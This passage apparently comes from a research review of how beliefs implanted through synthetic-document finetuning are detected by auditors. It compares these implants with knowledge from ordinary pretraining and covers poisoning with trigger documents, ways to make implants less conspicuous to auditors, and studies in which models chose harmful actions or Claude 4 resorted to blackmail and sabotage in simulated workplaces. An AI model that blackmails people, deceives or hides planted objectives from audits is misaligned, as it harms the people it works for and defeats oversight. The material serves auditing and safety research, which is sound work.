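| Conversations with unrelated data | 0% | 0% |
| Preference pairs only | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| Preference pairs with unrelated data | 0% | 0% |
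| Integrated preference training | 0% | 0.5% |

For the cake facts, training on documents left a clear trace that the other training methods did not, and adding web pages did not remove it. For Italian food, the trace was much fainter, and unmixed preference pairs left about as much as the documents did. Document training therefore does not always leave a readable trace, and the subject or the way the documents describe it may matter as well. The study has only one model for each training method and behaviour, so it can't separate these explanations.

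The document-only cake model otherwise looked much like the original. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and conversation were nearly unchanged, and a language model used to tell its reasoning from the original's was right 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. Checking only its abilities and written reasoning would have missed the trace in its activations.

Mixing in unrelated data can also change a model's style. In a separate set of model organisms with biases in medical reasoning, Wang, Bau and Wallace found that adding ordinary chat data made the models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. One chat dataset contained many formatted lists, and 11.1% of the reasoning from models trained with it used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model. These organisms were trained on sample answers or preference pairs, not synthetic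 documents, but the result suggests that builders of SDF models should also check the style of the data they mix in.

Among the 19 *Lottery* organisms, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76), so more natural organisms are not necessarily harder to interpret. Damage to a model can hide an implant from some tools, and preventing that damage could make those tools work better.

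### Using the implant without giving it away

Apollo Research left out the tag, and sometimes the web pages, because its models often failed to act on implanted information during tests, even when they could state it if asked. But models trained this way are more likely to bring the information up where it doesn't belong. Apollo advises keeping the web pages when the implant should be subtle, and considering omitting them when the model needs to use the information in tasks.

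For other model organisms, Donnelly and colleagues left out the tag, while *Shallow Beliefs* kept it and mixed in an equal share of ordinary pretraining documents. Nutter and colleagues found that keeping the tag limits reality drift but weakens the behaviour.

Apollo also tried to make models use the implant by writing documents closer to the test. For a test that involves rewriting TypeScript code, a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming may have no effect, while a document about how the rules apply to TypeScript services may work. Putting the test's own prompts at the start of the training documents worked best. However, it made some models give answers that resembled pretraining text and badly damaged their usefulness as assistants, so the team largely stopped using it. It would also make the corpus very easy to identify, because an auditor could search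 the training data for the test prompts.

How conspicuous an implanted belief can be depends on the experiment. A model mentioning the belief too often may not matter in a study of whether it acts on that belief, but in an audit it can make a method look better than it is. Researchers commenting on Arcadia Alignment's post described a tool that ranks a model's completions by how much more probable they are under that model than under a reference model. They reported that an auditor using the tool detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average and had a near-perfect score on the document-trained models. They warned that a future deceptive model would not leak its training data in this way, so the tool might do much worse on it.

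Builders may be able to reduce some of the marks without weakening the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace did this by moving an organism's weights part of the way back towards the original model's:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_organism.

An organism trained with an adapter can be scaled by multiplying the adapter's correction by q. In one medical organism trained on preference pairs, the biased answer was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as at full strength, but the reasoning was harder to distinguish from the original model's. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to meet the researchers' standard. They did not try this on a model trained on synthetic documents.

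## What would differ for knowledge learned in ordinary pretraining

A language model that has never trained on a synthetic document about cakes will still give 350°F as the usual oven temperature. It learned this from recipes, forum posts and cake-mix instructions that thousands of people wrote independently, scattered among trillions of tokens of other text. The documents used for the implants described so far, even those added in mid-training, were each generated from a single description of the implant and made up a large share of the data at some stage. An auditor looking for a harmful belief or objective that a model picked up from ordinary text could not count on the text having a single source or making up a large share of the data.

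### How a model learns a fact during pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this learning step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed pretraining OLMo from checkpoints saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. In two of their three set-ups, the model trained on each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or reworded. Each time, the model's log probability for the correct ending of a sentence about the passage quickly rose by a small amount and then fell partway back, so the gains accumulated.

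The sinking followed a regular pattern. Between t₁ and t₂ steps after the last peak, the share of the gain that the model retained fell by about

a · log(t₂ / t₁),

so the model forgot as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. When the researchers tested recall of the passage's own sentences at the middle checkpoint, a was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.21 after reworded ones. Varied text therefore lasts somewhat longer. The size of the initial jump hardly depended on how far pretraining had progressed. Chang, Park and colleagues infer that a model never learns a fact whose appearances are too far apart, however long pretraining continues.

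Would the cake documents be too far apart? Suppose that a builder scatters all 40,000 evenly through a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The model then trains on one every

15 trillion / 40,000 = 375 million tokens.

If each training step covers 4 million tokens, one document would appear about every 94 steps. That is close to the spacing in the OLMo experiment, but it would continue for the whole of pretraining instead of ten repetitions. Dilution alone would probably not stop a model from learning the claim.

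Contradicting text is a bigger obstacle. The passages about Mars had no competition, whereas most recipes give a temperature near 350°F. Suppose that one document in 10,000 gives an oven temperature for cakes, and that the corpus has 15 billion documents. The 40,000 synthetic documents then compete with 1.5 million others and make up

40,000 / 1,540,000 = 2.6%

of the text on the question. A model that simply reproduced these frequencies would answer 450°F about 2.6% of the time. SDF avoids the competition because its documents come last and nearly all the text on the subject at that stage agrees.

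Whether a model learns a fact in pretraining depends on more than the number of documents about it. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes experiments that added or removed pretraining documents relevant to a fact. Adding documents consistently helped learning and removing them hindered it, but adding them did not guarantee that the model learned the fact, and removing them did not always prevent it. Format also matters. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that models learn new documents better when they also train on versions rewritten as textbooks, questions and answers, or blog posts. Ordinary knowledge already appears in a similar variety of formats without deliberate rewriting.

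Still, a false belief that a model acquires in ordinary pretraining probably has to be common in the text about its subject, or concern a subject with little other text about it. Either way, an auditor who already suspects the subject has a reasonable chance of finding the claim in that text, but won't find the same invented institute in thousands of documents.

### Documents placed in pretraining on purpose

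Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. In some runs, about 1% of the tokens came from synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers gave each model many scenarios with a choice between an acceptable and a harmful action. Without synthetic documents, the model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Documents about bad behaviour raised this to 51%, and documents about good behaviour lowered it to 9%. On scenarios that no synthetic document covered, documents about good behaviour still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but documents about bad behaviour had no effect.

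Another of their models is more relevant to ordinary learning. The researchers filtered its pretraining data to remove text about AI and about menacing non-human intelligences, which made up 9.3% of the total. The rate of harmful choices fell from 45% to 31%. Part of the unfiltered model's tendency to make such choices therefore came from tens of billions of tokens of fiction, news, research and discussion. An auditor with that corpus could identify the subject matter responsible, but not a suspicious set of documents.

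Much less text is enough when no other training data contradicts it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered poisoned documents through their training data. Each document consisted of a piece of real text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were too few. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, probably in part because no clean document contains the trigger, so adding clean data does not contradict what the poisoned documents teach.

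| Text | Documents | Tokens per million in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cake documents in an ordinary SDF set | 40,000 | about 500,000 |
| The same documents in 15 trillion tokens | 40,000 | 1.3 |
| Trigger documents of Souly and colleagues, largest model | 250 | 1.6 |
| Good-behaviour documents of Tice and colleagues | about 7.5 million | about 10,000 |
| AI-related text that Tice and colleagues filtered out | not stated | about 93,000 |

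What a model learns in pretraining must also persist through post-training. Tice and colleagues gave their models identical post-training and a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model with good examples in its pretraining data chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model without synthetic documents. However, the model trained on bad examples also chose it less often than the model without synthetic documents. A finished model's behaviour can therefore be the opposite of what its pretraining documents would suggest. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites one study in which the effects of mid-training documents tended to disappear during reasoning training and another in which such effects could persist through reinforcement learning.

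### Searching 15 trillion tokens

Synthetic documents are much harder to find by random sampling in a pretraining corpus than in an isolated finetuning set. Suppose again that the 40,000 cake documents are scattered among 15 billion others. An auditor would have to read about 1.1 million random documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one synthetic document, whereas reading 20 from the finetuning set was almost certain to expose the implant.

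Counting phrases also becomes less effective. A phrase that appears in one ordinary document in a million will occur in 15,000 documents. If 12,000 of the synthetic documents also contain it, the total rises to 27,000, or 1.8 times the natural number. In the isolated set, the phrase is 150,000 times as frequent as in ordinary documents. The result depends heavily on how rare the phrase is.

| Ordinary documents containing the phrase | Natural count | Count with the implant | Increase |
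|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,512,000 | 1.008-fold |
| 1 in a million | 15,000 | 27,000 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 in 100 million | 150 | 12,150 | 81-fold |
| 1 in a billion | 15 | 12,015 | 801-fold |

A 1.8-fold increase might not stand out, because the auditor has to estimate the natural count from another collection of text, and two collections of web pages can easily differ by a factor of two. If the auditor knew the natural count, the increase would be unmistakable, since chance would rarely move a count of 15,000 by more than a few hundred. Names of invented institutes and products belong in the bottom rows and would still stand out, but the auditor would have to think of them or pick them out from an enormous list of phrases that recur for innocent reasons, such as the slogans of real companies.

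Searching for the model's own words avoids most of this problem, but it works only if the model repeats the documents' wording. OLMoTrace, the exact-matching tool of Liu and colleagues, searches 4.6 trillion tokens in seconds, and the size of the corpus hardly affects what it finds. When a phrase has more than ten matches, the tool picks ten at random. For the phrase with 12,000 synthetic and 15,000 natural occurrences, an average of 4.4 of the ten documents would be synthetic, and the chance of getting none would be about 0.3%.

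For most pretraining documents, OLMoTrace also gives the URL of the original web page. Documents in a laboratory corpus have no such URL. An auditor could use the URLs to check whether the matching pages come from unrelated sites or all from one.

The results differ for ordinary facts. In an example from Liu and colleagues, OLMo answers that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool finds the model's wording in ten documents. Many other documents presumably state the fact in different words. The search shows that the model could have learned the fact from its training data, but no single document is likely to be the reason it did.

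The same kind of index can help show that a text is absent. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* used one to check that OLMo 2 had not trained on any of its 36 test documents. An auditor can run the same check on a suspected article, but ruling out every paraphrase of its claim is much harder.

### Machine writing is no longer unusual

An auditor might instead run a detector of machine-written text over the whole corpus. Suppose it catches every synthetic document and wrongly flags only 0.1% of human-written ones. If people wrote everything except the 40,000 implanted documents, the detector would wrongly flag 15 million documents, or 375 for each implanted one.

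Detectors vary widely in how often they flag human-written text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested several on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining. They set one open detector to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts. It flagged 4.5% of English pages archived before 2022, when the web contained very little machine-written text, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates sometimes triggered them. A commercial detector, Pangram 4, flagged 2 of 20,100 pre-2022 pages. At that rate, it would still raise about 1.5 million false alarms in 15 billion documents.

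Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not single out the implanted documents, because many web pages now contain such text. From 5.1 million pages archived between 2019 and 2026, Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and 32.8% of English-only pages did. At the 24% rate, a corpus of 15 billion documents would have 3.6 billion containing machine writing, or 90,000 for each implanted one. The share in a real training corpus may be much lower, because it also includes older pages and developers filter it, but even 1% would be 150 million documents.

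Machine style is more informative where it is rare. Its estimated share was about 6% on American university and government sites and close to zero on pages archived before 2022. A cluster of machine-written pages in either group would deserve a closer look.

Developers also add machine-written text to pretraining data themselves. *AFCS* (2026) describes two pretraining recipes that use language models to rewrite web pages. WRAP turns passages into cleaner explanations or questions and answers, and Nemotron-CC applies several rewriting prompts. The AFCS method extracts facts from source documents and then generates text for each fact, much as an SDF pipeline works from key facts. A corpus that repeats the same facts across varied synthetic documents may therefore be meant to teach a model a subject such as chemistry or law.

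Some of this text is about the model's own character. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reports that Anthropic had used a set of training methods that includes SDF for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The documents discuss or illustrate Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. In one experiment, these documents and fictional stories about well-behaved AI reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a simulated workplace from 65% to 19%. The researchers eventually generated more than 300 million tokens, at least 15 times as many as in the cake corpus.

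Their pipeline branches like the usual one, but its design avoids several familiar marks of synthetic documents. Claude can write several documents of one kind in the same session, with the earlier ones in view. The instructions forbid placeholders, dates and experts with credentials, and call for critical and neutral documents as well as favourable ones. They also ban a list of common names, including Sarah and Chen.

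Interest in using synthetic documents to shape models' behaviour is growing. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), for example, tests whether such documents improve a model's behaviour more broadly than question-and-answer pairs with similar content. If an auditor finds signs that a production model was trained on synthetic reports about how an AI system behaves, the most likely explanation may now be that its developer did so deliberately. The auditor has to read the reports and compare them with what the developer meant to teach.

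### Attribution across a whole corpus

Influence methods do not depend on style, so they might seem better suited to ordinary knowledge. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied one such method, TrackStar, to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 160 billion tokens of its pretraining text, divided into 365 million passages. For each passage, TrackStar computes the gradient of the loss and divides each component by its typical size during training, so that a few large components don't dominate. It then compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature and scales the vector to length 1. A passage's score is the dot product of its vector and the vector for the model's answer.

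Computing a gradient for every passage takes roughly as much computation as training on the corpus again. At two bytes per number, storing the vectors for 15 billion documents would take about 2 petabytes. A large developer could do this for an important audit, but few outsiders could. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for training data of trillions of tokens.

Ranking also gets harder with more candidates. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues scored methods by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first passage that states the fact, so a method that always ranked such a passage first would score 1. The older method TRAK scored 0.401 when it searched among 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. TrackStar did far better than TRAK on the larger set, but a keyword search was still better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the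 fact.

TrackStar was best at finding passages that affect the answer. The researchers tested this by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Many of the influential passages did not state the fact. For a question about which country a college is in, such a passage might only make a common answer like "USA" more likely. As models became larger and trained on more text, influential passages stated the fact more often, so the difference between passages that influence an answer and passages that state it may be smaller for current models.

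Repetition also makes attribution harder. In finetuning tests by Yu and colleagues, repeating each fact in more documents affected attribution more than adding more facts to the training set did. A widely known fact may appear in millions of documents. An auditor dealing with an SDF corpus can fall back on removing the whole cluster of documents and retraining, but the documents behind an ordinary belief do not form a clearly bounded cluster.

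An auditor can still remove all text on a subject from the pretraining data, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI. Comparing training runs with and without that text gives direct causal evidence, and the auditor doesn't have to rank documents. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, even though the models were far smaller than current frontier systems. The auditor also has to know which subject to remove.

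### Recall and activations

Recall prompts are much less effective when the documents are a tiny part of the training data. If a model learned the distribution of its pretraining text perfectly, an empty prompt would produce one of the 40,000 cake documents about once in 375,000 samples. With an equal mix of untagged SDF documents and web pages, it would produce an SDF document half the time.

A prompt on the right subject works much better. If 2.6% of the documents about oven temperatures for cakes are synthetic, an ideal model continuing a document on that subject would follow the synthetic ones in 2.6% of samples. It would then take 114 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one that does, though real models are less accurate.

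Recall also reveals less about a belief learned in ordinary pretraining. An auditor who sees the same nonexistent Oxford study in several samples can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about reward models. Samples that express such a belief will cite a mix of real and invented sources, as samples on any other subject do. The auditor can learn from them what the model believes, but needs other evidence to recognise the belief as false or harmful.

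Detecting a belief from activation differences depends even more on the model having learned it late in training. If the model learned the belief in pretraining, both the pretrained checkpoint and the finished assistant contain it, so subtracting one's activations from the other's largely removes it. Using a checkpoint from before the model learned the belief would mix the belief with everything else the model learned afterwards.

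The cause of the readable shift would also disappear. Mixing in two web pages for each synthetic document removed most of the trace, and the scattered corpus would contain 375,000 other documents for each synthetic one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* therefore warns against treating narrowly finetuned models as realistic stand-ins for models that acquired a behaviour naturally.

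A developer who keeps checkpoints throughout pretraining can also ask every checkpoint the same questions. If the belief appears suddenly, its cause may lie in the data from just before. With a checkpoint every 50 billion tokens, this would narrow the search to one three-hundredth of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. If the belief strengthens gradually, the supporting documents are probably spread out, and comparing checkpoints will not locate them. Even a sudden appearance does not prove that the documents were grouped together, since a model may start to give an answer only after many small gains have added up.

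### When the signatures would be realistic

Harmful beliefs and objectives can also be introduced after ordinary pretraining. Someone who tampers with an open-weight model before redistributing it would do much the same as a builder of SDF organisms, training a finished assistant on a narrow set of data. So might a company that adapts a model to its own documents and introduces an error. The original model would often be public, so an auditor could compare it with the altered one. In these cases an auditor could realistically expect a late block of uniform data, so methods that detect one are useful.

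Developers also have reasons to put synthetic documents late in training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents by adding them only in the last 10% of base-model training, which lets a developer try a new version without repeating all of pretraining. If such a corpus accidentally taught an unwanted trait, its documents would share a source and a stage of training, as those for a laboratory implant do, and the developer would have a copy of them. But further training would follow, so the activation comparison would be harder than in the usual SDF experiment.

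A poisoned corpus could be even more uniform than an SDF corpus. Every document that Souly and colleagues inserted contained the same trigger, and the attack worked without any attempt at variety. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that a similar attack was effective and persistent when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the pretraining data. It also estimated that an attacker who edited Wikipedia at the right times could control up to 0.27% of OLMo's pretraining data. Those edits would share a source, which an auditor with the data could check.

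Poisoned pages would resemble SDF only partly, because they would be scattered among ordinary pages instead of arriving last. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. An attacker who wanted to change a common belief, instead of adding a trigger, would probably need many more documents to outweigh the text that contradicts it, which would make the attack easier to find by searching for the subject. But a careful attacker could vary the documents and spread them across many sites.

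Reinforcement learning that gives a model an objective may be late and narrow, but it need not involve any document that describes the objective, as with the reward signal behind OpenAI's goblins. An activation comparison might still detect such a change if the training was narrow enough.

One investigation of a production model points to pretraining instead. Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces, and Kutasov and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged this. They now think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in stories. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI, none written to address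 blackmail, reduced the misconduct. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because good examples could suppress a behaviour wherever it came from. But misconduct also fell during reinforcement learning in a model that had not trained on any of the new documents, which makes it less likely that reinforcement learning had created the problem. The researchers reached their conclusion by changing the training and the scenario, and did not identify any particular story that had taught Claude to blackmail people.
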